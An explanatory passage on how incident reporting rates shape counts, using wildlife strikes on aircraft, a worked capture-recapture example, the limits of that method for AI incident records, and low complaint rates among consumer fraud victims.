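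Wildlife strikes on aircraft are a rare case in which someone has estimated the share of incidents that get recorded. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that about 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft are reported to the US regulator. With that estimate, 910 reports would imply about 1,000 strikes.

One way to get such a figure is to compare two independent records. Suppose one list has 80 incidents, another has 50, and 40 are on both. The first list includes 40 of the second list's 50 incidents, so its recording probability is about 80%, and the true total is about 100. This method fails for most AI records because they draw on the same news stories and security blogs. Kumar and colleagues warn that the overlap between their sources can't reveal how many events never surfaced.

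A high reporting rate also limits how much better reporting can raise a count. If people already report 91% of wildlife strikes, perfect reporting would add only about 10%, so a doubling would have to mean more strikes. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which suggests that only about 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Fraud complaints could therefore rise about 20-fold with no increase in victims.
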